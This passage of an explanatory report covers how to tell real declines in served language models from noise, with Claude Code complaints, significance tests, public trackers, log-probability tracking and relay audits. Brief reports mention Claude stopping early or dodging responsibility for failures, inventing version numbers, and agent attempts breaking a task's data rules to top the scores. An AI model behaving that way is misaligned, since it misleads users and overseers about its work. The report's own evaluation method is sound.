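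Some of the other measures are weaker than they look. benvanik reports that a script Ben wrote to catch Claude trying to stop early or avoid responsibility for a failure was triggered 173 times after March 8 and never before. But Ben built the script in response to such incidents, so it probably wasn't running during the good period. The text also emphasizes a 642% increase in Ben's use of the word "simplest", but its figures suggest a rise from about 4 uses to 19. In a table of reasoning by hour of the day, the highest value is four times the normal level, but it comes from just 13 blocks of reasoning at 1 a.m.

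### Hidden reasoning or less reasoning?

According to the audit, quality fell as Claude Code began to hide the model's reasoning, which went from fully visible on March 4 to fully hidden by March 12. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, writing as bcherny, replied that this setting changed only the display. Claude still reasoned as before, but the files on the user's computer no longer contained the text of its reasoning. A model that analysed those files could have wrongly concluded that Claude was reasoning less.

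This objection answers the audit's claim about March, but not all of its findings. The audit estimated that the typical length of Claude's reasoning had already fallen by 67% in late February, when all of it was still visible. Cherny offered two explanations. The first was that Claude Code had switched to adaptive thinking, in which the model decides how long to reason, when Opus 4.6 launched on February 9. The second was the cut to medium effort, but that came in early March, too late to explain the February drop. Most of the audit's good period also came before February 9, so the audit may partly be comparing two different models.

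Shorter reasoning isn't always worse, and Cherny wrote that adaptive thinking generally worked better than a fixed budget. But in a separate comment, Cherny described five transcripts from another dissatisfied customer, whose sessions had all used high effort. Claude had not reasoned at all in the turns where it invented details, such as a version number or a list of software packages, while the turns with deep reasoning were correct. Cherny suspected that adaptive thinking gave some turns too little reasoning, and suggested turning it off while the team investigated.

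A customer chose the five transcripts because they went wrong, so they can't show how common the problem was. If Cherny was right, though, adaptive thinking can increase sampling variance. The amount of reasoning depends on the tokens the model draws, so of two identical requests at the same effort, one could get careful thought and the other none. To the user, the reply without reasoning would look like it came from a weaker model. Anthropic's account of the three changes doesn't list adaptive thinking as a cause, so it is a plausible but unconfirmed explanation for the complaints from February.

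### Reports since April 2026

Companies have since traced some other complaints to a cause, as OpenAI did with the Codex faults of September 2026. Other reports begin with much less information. On October 27, 2026, OpenAI opened an incident on its status page, *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026), for three parts of its developer interface. In the first notice, OpenAI said only that it was investigating a potential issue. It didn't give a cause or make clear whether replies were worse or just slower or less reliable. A developer who got a bad reply that morning had reason to suspect a fault, but no confirmation yet that one had affected the reply.

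Outsiders can also find a change without learning its cause. Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, using the same model name in OpenAI's API. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed by the second test. The name was an alias, so it may have pointed to a new snapshot by then. The same paper criticises this and similar studies for not stating how small a change they could reliably detect. Without knowing how far the balance would shift between two tests of an unchanged model, readers can't tell how much of the reversal came from a change in the model.

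## How to compare two versions without mistaking noise for change

Before comparing two versions of a model, a tester needs to know how much one version's scores vary when nothing has changed. On small or difficult tests, that variation can be larger than the change the tester is looking for.

### How much unchanged models' scores vary

In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine reasoning models 20 times each on three math tests, changing only the random seed. Each of the 30 questions on AIME 2024, a math competition, is worth 3.3 percentage points, and scores varied by up to 15 points. They call this a standard deviation, but the score on 30 independent answers can't have a standard deviation above 9.1 points, so 15 is probably the gap between a model's best and worst runs.

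Hochlehnert and colleagues therefore recommend averaging at least ten runs on small tests. When they rechecked published training methods this way, many of the reported gains disappeared. The OpenRS models' published gains were 10 to 15 points on several tests, but they found no significant improvement over the original model. DeepScaleR-1.5B did improve, averaging 37.0% on AIME 2024, compared with 28.7% for the model it was trained from.

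Even an average over several runs can vary by chance. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) tested the small model Qwen3-1.7B on AIME 2024 with three seeds, using eight answers per question for each seed. The average scores were 43.8%, 47.5% and 42.9%. When averaged across four competitions, the three seeds' scores were only 1.3 points apart, because luck on one test partly cancelled out luck on another. *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) also warns that two sets of five runs can give different impressions of the same model.

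Software agents' scores also vary between runs, even on much larger tests. Bjarnason and colleagues ran each of their setups ten times on 500 software problems. The best and worst runs of the same setup were between 2.2 and 6.0 points apart, and the typical standard deviation was 1.5 points. A 2-point difference between single runs of two versions could easily be luck.

In the flight-delay experiment by Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, six pairings of an agent and a model made 52 attempts each. The typical standard deviation between repeated attempts by the same pairing was larger than the spread between the six pairings' averages. When two pairings were compared on three attempts each, the weaker one came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time.

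Some tests are much steadier. *AgentLens* (2026) ran one coding agent five times and got a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a 100-point scale. Of its 32 test cases, 15 always passed, one always failed, and 16 had mixed results. *DERELAB* (2026) gave eight models 20 different sets of easy logic questions and found no significant differences between the sets. Finding out how noisy a test is for a given model requires running it more than once.

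### Setting up a fair comparison

The tester should change only the thing under test. To compare two snapshots, they should name the dated versions and keep the prompt, harness, reasoning effort, sampling settings and length limit the same. They should also rerun the old version rather than rely on a published score. For example, the index described in Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology* went through eight versions between May and November 2026, which replaced or regraded all three of its original tests, so a score from May and one from November measure different things.

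The tester should choose the tasks before seeing how either version does on them. A folder of past successes is a bad choice because some of them were lucky, so even an unchanged model will fail some of those tasks on a second try.

It's best to alternate between the versions, ideally over several days. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka fixed their model names and agent versions, but they could not control the hosted services' builds, load or routing. If a tester runs the old version on Monday and the new one on Tuesday, a server fault on Tuesday will look like a worse model. If the tester alternates, the fault should affect both versions about equally.

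Each version should attempt each task several times, each in a new conversation. The tester should keep every output, including refusals, errors and timeouts, and decide in advance how to score them. If one version's replies are the best of four candidates, the other version needs four candidates and the same selector. Otherwise an unchanged model's score could fall from 76% to 30%, as in the earlier example.

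The tester should also save the result for every question, not just the total for each run. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compares two ways to estimate how much of the noise comes from random variation in the model's answers. In an example with 100 questions and five runs, the estimate based on the five totals had about 500 times the variance of the estimate based on individual results.

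Whoever grades the replies should not know which version wrote them. A script or a friend can remove the version names and shuffle the replies. If both versions give the same final answer to a question with one right answer, that question doesn't need grading, because it can't favour either version. A language model can act as the judge for much of the other grading, but people should check a sample of its grades, including some it was very confident about. Zhou, Xie and Liu (2026), in *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates*, warn that a judge can overstate an update's gain if it shares the biases of the signal that developers used to make the update.

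Finally, anyone comparing two versions should check whether the highest-scoring attempts followed the rules. Ten of the 312 attempts at the flight-delay task broke its data rules, including the seven with the highest scores. A few such attempts could make one version look much better than it is.

### Should both versions use the same settings?

To find out whether a product got worse for its users, a tester should run each version with the settings its users get, even if those settings differ. To find out whether the weights got worse, the tester should use the same settings for both versions.

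Doing both can help find the cause. A decline that appears only at the defaults points to the settings or the harness, as with Claude Code's lower default effort in March 2026.

Using the same settings for both versions can still be unfair if those settings suit one version much better. Bjarnason and colleagues found that a temperature of 0, which some testers choose to reduce noise, didn't make scores any steadier. It also cut the success rate of one model, DeepSWE-preview, from 31.4% to 20.4%, while another, Devstral-2, scored about the same at both temperatures. A comparison at temperature 0 would have made DeepSWE-preview look much weaker than it is in normal use. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend finding the best temperature and top-p for each model, then keeping them fixed across tests. The tester should choose these settings on separate questions, because otherwise the version tried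 at more settings has more chances to get a high score by luck.

A length limit can also favour one version. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (Yang, 2026) compared DeepScaleR-1.5B with the model it was trained from. With a limit of about 8,000 tokens, the original model hit the limit in 30.6% of attempts, compared with 12.2% for DeepScaleR. With about 32,000 tokens, the figures were 5.6% and 0.4%. Part of the performance gap at the lower limit therefore came from the limit. If a new version thinks for longer, a tight limit could make it look worse even if its reasoning is better.

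### Two kinds of noise

A test score contains prediction noise, which comes from sampling different answers to the same question, and data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. One version might score higher just because the test happens to include more questions it tends to answer correctly, and repeating the same test would not reveal this.

In a paired comparison, both versions answer the same questions, and the tester looks at the difference between them on each one. The variance of this difference has two parts:

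total variance = data variance + prediction variance

If there are N questions and each version answers every question k times, the standard error of the average difference is:

SE = √((data variance + prediction variance / k) / N)

More draws per question reduce only the prediction noise, while more questions reduce both.

Pairing helps because a question that is hard for one version is usually hard for the other, so much of the variation in difficulty cancels out. Wang illustrates this with HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, for two models that each solve about half:

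| Method | Standard error of the difference | Smallest difference with p < 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer each | 6% | 11% |
| Unpaired, averaged over many answers | 4% | 8% |
| Paired, one answer each | 4% | 8% |
| Paired, averaged over many answers | 1–2% | 2–4% |

Pairing requires no extra model runs if the tester has saved the result for each question. Averaging requires more runs, but it often helps a lot because Wang found that prediction noise is usually larger than data noise in paired comparisons.

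New questions help even more. Suppose the prediction variance is 0.20 and the data variance is 0.05, which are plausible values for two similar models that each answer about half the questions correctly:

| Questions | Answers per question | Answers per version | Standard error | Smallest difference with p < 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1.6 points | 3.1 points |
| 1,000 | 5 | 5,000 | 0.9 points | 1.9 points |
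| 1,000 | 20 | 20,000 | 0.8 points | 1.5 points |
| 5,000 | 1 | 5,000 | 0.7 points | 1.4 points |

Asking five thousand questions once each gives a more precise result than asking a thousand questions 20 times each, with a quarter as many answers. Yang also found that adding problems was far more effective than drawing more answers to the same ones. Repeating questions makes sense when good ones are scarce, as they are for most users, or when the tester wants to know how consistent a version is.

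Sometimes data noise doesn't matter. A company that sends the same 50 kinds of request every day may only want to know whether the answers to those requests got worse. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The error bar for accuracy on the fixed set only needs to include prediction noise. A claim that a model "got worse" in general is about the wider population, so its error bar needs to include data noise as well.

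### Counting losses and gains

For answers that are either right or wrong, there is a simple paired test. Kübler and colleagues adapted it from one that the statistician Quinn McNemar published in 1947. The tester ignores every question on which the versions have the same result, then counts the losses (only the old version was right) and the gains (only the new version was right). If the versions are equally accurate, each of these changed results is equally likely to be a loss or a gain, like a coin toss. With b losses and c gains, the chance of seeing at least b losses is:

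p = Σ C(b + c, i) / 2ᵇ⁺ᶜ

The sum runs over i from b to b + c. The test is one-sided, meaning it checks only for a decline, so the tester should choose it before seeing the results.

Suppose the two versions answer the same 1,000 questions. Both are right on 450 and both are wrong on 450. Only the old version is right on 62, and only the new version on 38, so the score drops from 51.2% to 48.8%. An unpaired test treats these as scores on two unrelated sets of questions. The standard error of the difference is then 2.2 points and p is about 0.14, so the drop of 2.4 points could easily be chance. A paired test uses only the 100 questions where one version was right and the other was wrong. If the versions were equally accurate, the old one would be right on at least 62 of these only about 1% of the time, so the same replies give much stronger evidence of a decline.

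This result depends on how many answers change. With random sampling, an unchanged model that is right half the time might give different results on 250 of the 1,000 questions. The same drop of 2.4 points could then come from 137 losses and 113 gains, for which p is about 0.07. Averaging several answers per question would make the test more sensitive, but the scores would no longer be just right or wrong, so Kübler and colleagues recommend a permutation test instead. In a simple form of this test, a computer randomly chooses whether to swap the two versions' results on each question, repeats this thousands of times, and counts how often the difference is at least as large as the real one.

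Kübler and colleagues tried their method on language models that engineers had compressed to run faster. They first reran an unchanged Llama model at temperature 0, in some cases with different software or hardware. Rounding changed between 1.3% and 2.8% of its results, but losses and gains roughly balanced, and the test correctly found no decline. Storing some of the model's calculations in a less precise number format lowered its accuracy by 0.79 points over about 25,000 questions. The test gave p = 0.00002 for this drop, which many people would have dismissed as noise.

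The smallest overall drop that was significant on this test was 0.3 points, for a larger Llama model on about 20,000 questions. The evidence for this drop is weaker (p = 0.025). By the paper's formula for the test's power, a real drop of that size would be significant about two-thirds of the time.

They also suggest leaving out questions whose results are unlikely to change. They ran the original model ten times on 12,032 questions and found 5,604 on which it was always right or always wrong. Removing such questions nearly halved the test but kept 86% of the changed results for one compressed model and 89% for another. The shorter test saves money when the expected change is small and general. It is a poor way to look for a new fault, because it leaves out easy tasks that the old version always got right and a fault might break.

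### How many runs are enough?

The necessary number of runs depends mostly on the size of the change. For an unpaired comparison of success rates p₁ and p₂, the number of independent runs per version is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate at 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning it will detect a real change of this size four times in five. Telling 58% from 54% takes about 2,400 runs per version. Detecting a change half as large takes about four times as many.

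A paired comparison needs fewer questions than an unpaired one. It takes roughly 7.85 × f / d² questions, where f is the share of questions on which the two versions' results differ and d is the change in accuracy. Detecting a change of 4 points (d = 0.04) takes about 1,200 questions if a quarter of the results differ and about 490 if a tenth do.

With only 100 independent runs of each version, a tester has about a 9% chance of detecting a fall from 58% to 54%. Finding "no significant difference" would therefore be almost no evidence about whether the model had declined. A significant result would be misleading, because the measured gap would have to be at least 14 points, more than three times the real one.

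Bjarnason and colleagues calculated how many runs of their 500-problem software test are needed to detect a difference between agents. With typical noise, detecting a 5-point difference takes two runs per agent, a 2-point difference takes nine, and a 1-point difference takes 36. These figures account only for prediction noise, so they apply only to differences on those 500 problems. For the single flight-delay task, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka estimated that telling the agents apart would take roughly 39 to 113 attempts with each.

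Before starting, the tester should decide how large a change would matter. With enough data, even a drop of 0.1 points becomes statistically significant, though no user would notice it. Zhou and colleagues therefore allow three conclusions: the update improved accuracy, worsened it, or changed it by less than a chosen tolerance. In the example with 62 losses and 38 gains, the 95% confidence interval for the drop runs from about 0.4 to 4.4 points. The new version is probably worse, but with a tolerance of 1 point, the tester can't tell whether the decline is large enough to matter.

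### Checking the results too often

A false-alarm rate of 5% applies only if the tester tests for significance once, after a preset number of questions. If they test five times as the data come in and stop at the first significant result, the rate is about 14%. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Rank Confidence Sequences*, simulated six equally accurate models and checked their ranking 200 times. Standard methods with a nominal error rate of 5% produced at least one false conclusion in 30% to 51% of the simulations.

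A user who becomes convinced that a model has declined has often tried a few prompts, seen nothing clear, tried some more, and stopped when the new version was well behind.

One solution is to schedule the checks in advance and use a stricter significance threshold for each. With five evenly spaced checks, that threshold is about 1.6% instead of 5%. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (2026) recommends such planned checks to save time and data, but notes that a repeat of the evaluation may stop at a different point.

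Another solution lets the tester check after every answer. An imaginary gambler starts with $1 and bets that the new version is worse. Each loss by the new version multiplies the gambler's money by 1.24, and each gain multiplies it by 0.76. If the versions are equally good, the bets are fair, and the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 5%. The tester can stop and report a decline as soon as the gambler has $20. Khosravi and Huo use bets like this to rank several models, and Zhou and colleagues use them to judge updates with as few human labels as possible.

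The freedom to stop at any time makes the test less sensitive. After 62 losses and 38 gains, the gambler has about $18, and no other fixed bet would have done better. The result that gave p = 0.01 in a single planned test therefore falls just short of the $20 needed here, unless the gambler reached $20 earlier.

### Testing many things at once

Someone who runs 20 independent tests on an unchanged model, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, has a 64% chance of seeing at least one statistically significant decline. The simplest correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, so each test needs p < 0.0025.

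This correction can miss a small decline that runs across all the tests. Kübler and colleagues offer three ways to combine the tests. The tester can pool all the questions and run a single test on the losses and gains, which works best when the decline is general. To find a decline limited to one subject, the tester can take the largest standardized drop and work out how often chance would produce one at least that large among so many tests. Fisher's method, which combines the p-values of the separate tests, is a compromise between the two.

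The choice of test can change the conclusion. One compressed Llama model lost only 0.11 points overall, and the pooled test gave p = 0.21, but the test of the largest drop gave p = 0.014 because the losses were uneven. Kübler and colleagues flag a model if any of the three tests gives p < 0.05, which could raise the false-alarm rate to as much as 15%. They used this rule to detect a 0.3-point drop, with p-values of 0.025, 0.046 and 0.076. A strict correction for using three tests would raise the smallest to 0.075, so that drop could still be chance.

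Wang suggests combining z-scores, which are differences divided by their standard errors. With equal weights, the combined score is the sum of the z-scores divided by the square root of the number of tests. Four tests that each show a decline with a z-score of 1.2 are unconvincing separately, but their combined score is 4.8/2 = 2.4, and a score that high would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. The tests have to use different questions, and the tester should include every one they ran.

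### When the better version depends on the number of attempts

A new version can be better for people who use the first reply and worse for people who generate many and keep one that works. Wang gives an extreme example. Model A has a 10% chance of solving any problem on each attempt, while Model B always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest. With one attempt per problem, B scores 50% and A scores 10%. If a perfect selector picks out any correct attempt, A overtakes B at seven attempts and eventually solves every problem, while B stays at 50%.

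Researchers have often reported this kind of reversal after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, with the trained model having a higher pass@1 but the original having a higher pass@k when k is large. Yang counted a reversal as real only if the trained model was significantly ahead at some number of attempts and significantly behind at a larger one, after allowing for all the values of k examined. Of nine published models tested at common length limits, only one passed, narrowly, and none did after a correction for the number of models.

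Yang then used 1,060 new problems and a limit of about 32,000 tokens. Two models with 1.5 billion parameters did fall behind their original, somewhere between 11 and 63 attempts. Two models with 7 billion parameters showed no significant loss with up to 128 attempts. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) argues that every gain in pass@1 comes with a loss at some larger k. These results neither confirm nor rule that out, since the 7-billion-parameter models could still fall behind after 128 attempts. Either way, the paper's proposal that developers report the largest loss at any k alongside pass@1 is sensible.

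The reversals came from a small share of the problems. The original model had solved two of them in 14 of 128 attempts each. After training, one trained model solved the first in 105 attempts and the second in none. In general, 2% to 3% of the problems that the original could solve became almost impossible for the trained model, which kept giving the same wrong answer. The new version was worse for anyone who needed one of those problems solved.

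A comparison should therefore use the number of attempts people make in practice. For a chat app, this is usually one or two. For a coding tool that generates ten candidates and tests them all, pass@10 is more relevant than pass@1.

### A test that one user can run

A single user can't detect a change of 2 points, but can check for a decline large enough to disrupt their work. This version takes 200 replies:

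1. Choose 20 tasks from recent work without looking at how well the model did on them, for example every tenth request from last month. Write down what a good reply to each must contain.
2. Give each task to both versions five times, alternating between them. Start a new conversation each time, turn off memory, and use the same instructions and reasoning effort.
3. Save all the replies, including refusals and errors. Have a script or a friend remove the version names and shuffle them.
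4. Grade every reply as good or bad, then restore the names.
5. For each task, note which version had more good replies, and leave out the ties.
6. Calculate p as in the test of losses and gains, counting each task once.

If the new version is worse on 12 tasks, better on 3 and tied on 5, p is about 0.018, which is good evidence of a decline on this kind of work. With 11 worse and 4 better, p is 0.059, which isn't quite enough. In that case, the user should repeat the whole test with 20 new tasks rather than keep adding replies until the result looks clear.

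If all the tasks are equally hard, this test will detect a fall in the success rate from 70% to 50% about 75% of the time, but a fall from 70% to 65% only about 11% of the time. If the test finds no clear difference, a severe decline is therefore unlikely, but a small one could easily have gone undetected.

Many users can't go back to the old version after an update. They can run the tasks now, keep all 100 replies, and run the tasks again if they later suspect a decline. They should grade the old and new replies together, so that a change in their own standards affects both equally. This comparison can't separate a change in the model's weights from a change in the harness, which is the app around the model. If it shows a clear decline and a developer interface still offers the same snapshot, the user can repeat the tasks there and grade the results mixed in with the old replies. If the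 decline disappears, the harness is the more likely cause.

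## How outsiders watch a served model for changes

Few people have time to grade hundreds of replies every month to check whether a model has declined, but some outsiders test models continuously and publish the results. They either repeat a benchmark and track the score, or test directly whether the model's output probabilities have changed.

### Marginlab's daily test of Claude Code

Anthropic's account of its 2025 faults prompted Marginlab, a group with no ties to the leading AI companies, to build a public tracker of Claude Code. Every day it gives Claude Code 50 tasks from SWE-Bench-Pro, a set of real software problems, and records the share solved. The tracker always uses the newest release of Claude Code and a current top model, according to Marginlab's description in qwesr123's *Independent Performance Tracker for Claude Code Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench-Pro*. It therefore tests the model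 and the harness together, much as customers use them, but readers can't tell from a lower score which of the two is responsible.

A daily score based on fifty tasks is very noisy. If Claude Code solves 58% of tasks on average and the results are independent, the score has a standard deviation of √(0.58 × 0.42/50), or 7 percentage points. A daily change therefore has to reach about 14 points before the tracker counts it as significant. The daily test would detect a real fall of 4 points only about 8% of the time.

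In late January 2026 the tracker flagged a smaller drop over a longer period, which it marked as statistically significant. Claude Opus 4.5's pass rate over the previous month's 655 runs was 54%, down from a baseline of 58%. The alert led to a long argument on Hacker News, which is mirrored on the site frontpage.

### Was the January fall real?

Whether sampling variance could explain the change in score depends partly on how precisely Marginlab knew the baseline. If the 58% baseline is exact, only the new score contains noise. Its standard error is 1.9 points, and p is about 0.04. If the baseline also came from 655 runs, the standard error of the difference is 2.7 points, and p is about 0.14. A commenter called crazygringo suspected that Marginlab had allowed for uncertainty in only one of the two scores.

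The baseline would have needed more than 5,000 runs for a 4-point fall to be significant, which would take over 100 days at 50 runs a day. Anthropic had released Opus 4.5 only in late November, and the tracker's chart began on January 8. One commenter wondered whether January 8 had been an unusually good day. If Marginlab took its baseline from a period of unusually high scores, an ordinary month would look like a decline. Another commenter asked why the chosen level counted as a baseline, and nobody answered.

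However, these calculations treat every run as a new, randomly chosen task, while the tracker seems to repeat the same 50. To take invented figures, suppose Claude Code always solves 20 of them, never solves 12, and solves each of the other 18 half the time. It still averages 58%, but only the 18 uncertain tasks add prediction noise, so the standard deviation of the daily score falls from 7.0 to 4.2 points. The p-value for the January fall then becomes much smaller:

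| | Baseline exact | Baseline from 655 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Each run a new random task | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| Same 50 tasks, as in the example | below 0.001 | 0.02 |

Under the assumptions in the bottom row, the fall would be fairly good evidence of a decline on those 50 tasks, though not on software work in general. Choosing between the rows would require the results for each task, not just the overall pass rates.

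Two other problems weaken the alarm. Runs on the same day share a server load and a version of Claude Code, so they can fail together. Neither row includes this noise. The tracker also checks for daily, weekly and monthly changes, which gives it many chances to raise a false alarm. Even with an exact baseline, a daily check with a 5% false-alarm rate would have a 68% chance of flagging at least one day between January 8 and January 29 on an unchanged service.

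The commenter ofirpress, a co-author of the original SWE-bench test, thought much of the movement could come from running only 50 tasks once a day. He recommended running 300 tasks five or ten times a day, which would lower the threshold for a daily change from 14 points to about 2 but require 30 to 60 times as many runs. The tracker's developer agreed that the daily results were not very useful and said 50 tasks cost $100 to $150 a day at API prices. At that rate, the larger test would cost at least $3,000 a day.

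Ofirpress also blamed some of the variation on overloaded servers, and others replied that a tracker should detect exactly that. Another commenter, samusiam, argued that if a busy service silently sends requests to a worse server, users get worse replies and the score should fall. But if the service returns an "overloaded" message, the benchmark may record a failure even though a user would just try again later.

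Thariq, a member of the Claude Code team, wrote in the same discussion that Anthropic had introduced a problem in the harness on January 26 and undone it on January 28. He didn't describe its effect on quality. The problem could have affected at most three of the daily tests, or about 150 of the 655 runs. To lower the monthly average by 4 points on its own, it would have had to cut the pass rate on those days by more than 17 points, to about 41%. It may have contributed to the month's decline, but it is unlikely to explain all of it unless its effect was that large.

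### What the tracker showed in spring 2026

The tracker did not confirm the next big wave of complaints. On April 6, StanAngeloff reported worse results from Claude in *Claude Code is unusable for complex engineering tasks with the Feb updates*, but added that Marginlab's tracker showed "Nominal". By then, Claude Code had had a lower default effort for a month, and the bug that deleted earlier reasoning had been active for 11 days.

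The tracker had little chance of catching the bug, which appeared only in sessions left idle. The lower effort could have affected the score if the tracker used the default setting, but Anthropic had described the loss as slight. With Opus 4.6, the score had to change by 4.8 points over a week's 350 runs, or by 2.3 points over 1,400 runs, to set off an alarm, according to *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift*. A loss of 1 or 2 points would probably not have set off either alarm. The "Nominal" status was therefore good evidence that performance had not collapsed on short, uninterrupted tasks, but weak evidence against the problems users were reporting.

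One reply to StanAngeloff suggested that Anthropic might treat paid API requests better than ordinary subscribers' requests, so a tracker that used the API would miss the decline. The tracker's developer had said earlier that the tracker ran on a $200-a-month subscription, which makes this explanation less likely. A company could recognize the benchmark's tasks and give them special treatment, but the commenter offered no evidence that Anthropic did.

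Another public tracker tries to detect small, lasting changes sooner. AI Stupid Level's *Claude Opus 4.5 Benchmark & Live Performance Score (2026)* describes tests of coding, reasoning and tool use, and a method called CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum". A simple version adds up each day's shortfall from the expected score, less a small allowance, and resets the total to zero whenever it would become negative:

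C_today = max(0, C_yesterday + expected score − today's score − allowance)

Good days keep cancelling bad ones while the service is unchanged, but the total keeps growing after a real decline. Suppose the daily score has a standard deviation of 7 points, as in the first calculation for Marginlab, and the allowance is 2 points. An alarm set at a total of 43 would go off by mistake about once a year. It would detect a lasting 4-point fall after about 20 days on average, which is much better than judging each day separately but still slow.

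### Tracking log probabilities

Benchmark trackers need so many runs largely because they observe randomly sampled outputs. Some services also return the log probabilities of the most likely tokens, so an outsider can compare the model's probabilities directly, without averaging out the randomness over many runs.

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, built a test on this idea. It works as follows:

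1. Send the model a single letter, "x", and ask for one token of output along with the log probabilities of the top candidates. Repeat this, for example ten times.
2. Do the same later, or with another service that is supposed to run the same model.
3. If a token is missing from one reply's list of top candidates, give it the lowest log probability on that list, since its true value can't be higher.
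4. Average each token's log probability within each set of replies, and calculate the average difference between the two sets.
5. Shuffle the replies between the two sets many times, and count how often the difference is at least as large as the real one.

If a_i and b_i are token i's averages in the two sets, and there are m tokens, the difference in step 4 is:

S = (1/m) Σ |a_i − b_i|

For example, if two tokens have averages of −0.70 and −1.20 in the first set and −0.72 and −1.10 in the second, S is (0.02 + 0.10)/2, or 0.06. If shuffling almost never gives a difference that large, something has changed. Shuffling is necessary because rounding errors, which also make replies vary at temperature 0, make log probabilities vary a little even on an unchanged service. The temperature setting doesn't affect the test, which uses the model's probabilities at T = 1.

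To find out how small a change the test could detect, the researchers made 58 altered versions of each of five small open-weight models. They trained some of them a little further, removed some of the weights from others, or added random noise to the weights. They compared their test with two others, one that asks 100 multiple-choice algebra questions and one that compares the wording of longer replies:

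| Test | Accuracy (AUC) | Cost of hourly requests for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Log probabilities | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Wording of replies | 0.670 | $146 |

The AUC is the chance that a test gives a larger difference for an altered model than for an unaltered one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The accuracy estimates for log probabilities and algebra questions have overlapping margins of error, so the better average could be partly luck. The two methods differ greatly in cost, though. The cost estimates are based on GPT-4.1's prices and one round of requests an hour, so collecting ten new replies takes ten hours.

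Log probabilities were also far more sensitive to some changes. They reliably revealed the removal of about 0.1% of a model's weights, while the algebra questions did so only when about 6% were removed, and the wording test only at 50%. Log probabilities could also reveal a single step of further training on one conversation. None of the three tests was good at detecting LoRA, a kind of training that uses relatively little compute and adds a small set of new weights to the model.

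Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 endpoints, each a particular model at a particular provider, every hour for more than four months. They found 37 likely changes, 34 of them on open-weight models. Among six of the providers, the rate ranged from 0.8 changes per endpoint per year at Chutes to 2.2 at Fireworks. A 5% false-alarm rate would have produced more than a thousand alarms on this much data, so the 37 must have passed a much stricter threshold.

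An endpoint that nominally serves one fixed open-weight model can therefore change even when the model's developer hasn't released anything new. But the 34 changes don't prove that open-weight services change more often than others, since the count also depends on how many of each kind the researchers watched. Only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter returned log probabilities.

### Questions on the border between two answers

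*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a later test that needs only the model's replies. The researchers look for "border inputs", prompts for which the model's two most likely first tokens are almost exactly tied. At a very low temperature, replies to these prompts vary, but even a tiny change in the model can break the tie and make the reply the same every time.

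The temperature formula explains why. If the top two tokens' scores differ by g, the first token's probability is p = 1/(1 + exp(−g/T)). A small change d in that gap moves p by about d × p(1 − p)/T, while the variance of a single draw is p(1 − p). The strength of the evidence per draw, measured as the squared change divided by the variance, is:

d² × p(1 − p) / T²

When two tokens are exactly tied, p(1 − p) is 1/4, so lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.01 makes the evidence 10,000 times as strong. If their scores differ by 0.02, the higher-scoring token has a probability of 50.5% at T = 1 and 88% at T = 0.01. When one token is clearly ahead, lowering the temperature weakens the evidence, because p(1 − p) shrinks much faster than 1/T² grows, and the model gives the same token before and after a small change.

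Border inputs are easy to find. The researchers send random prompts three times each at the lowest available temperature and keep those that produce different tokens. If two tokens are equally likely, both will appear in three tries 75% of the time. For most services tested, the search took fewer than 1,500 requests. The researchers then sample the chosen prompts repeatedly to record the usual answers, and sample them again later. If a prompt used to give two answers equally often, an unchanged service has about a 0.2% chance of giving the same answer ten times in a row.

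In tests on altered models, this method was about as accurate as tracking log probabilities and cost about a thirtieth as much as comparable methods that use only the model's text. A further trial covered 131 endpoints, spanning 78 models and 34 providers. But the method needs a low temperature, and many of the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google ignore or reject the temperature setting. At T = 1, a border input is hardly more useful than many other prompts.

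### Checking a reseller

Many customers buy access to a model through a relay, a company that passes their requests on to others. A dishonest relay could charge for an expensive model and use a cheaper one. The customer would then get worse replies even though the expensive model had not changed.

*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares a relay with a trusted service by asking both to choose from a short list, such as numbers, letters or colors. Models are bad at choosing at random, and each favors different options. Because each reply is a random draw, a single "blue" is almost worthless as evidence, but 50 replies show how often a model picks each color.

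An audit uses five such questions and 250 requests to the relay. Each question gives a p-value for the difference between the two services, and the researchers combine the five with a method that emphasizes the smallest. With equal weights, the combined statistic is the average of tan(π(0.5 − p)), and the overall p-value is:

0.5 − arctan(average)/π

If four questions give no evidence of a change (p = 0.5 each) and the fifth gives p = 0.001, the overall p-value is 0.005, so the four uninformative questions weaken the evidence but don't hide it.

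The researchers tried all 240 ways of substituting one of 16 models for another and report high detection rates at a 5% significance level. For four of the models, they estimated that an audit cost between $0.003 and $0.048, as long as the trusted model's answers were already on file. Old answers can cause a false alarm if the developer updates the real model, because an honest relay will no longer match them.

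A relay can also fail the audit without switching models. For some models, even minor changes to the system prompt or settings were enough to cause a failure, and the test can't determine the cause. A dishonest relay that recognizes the audit questions could pass by sending only those to the real model.

### From a detected change to a complaint about quality

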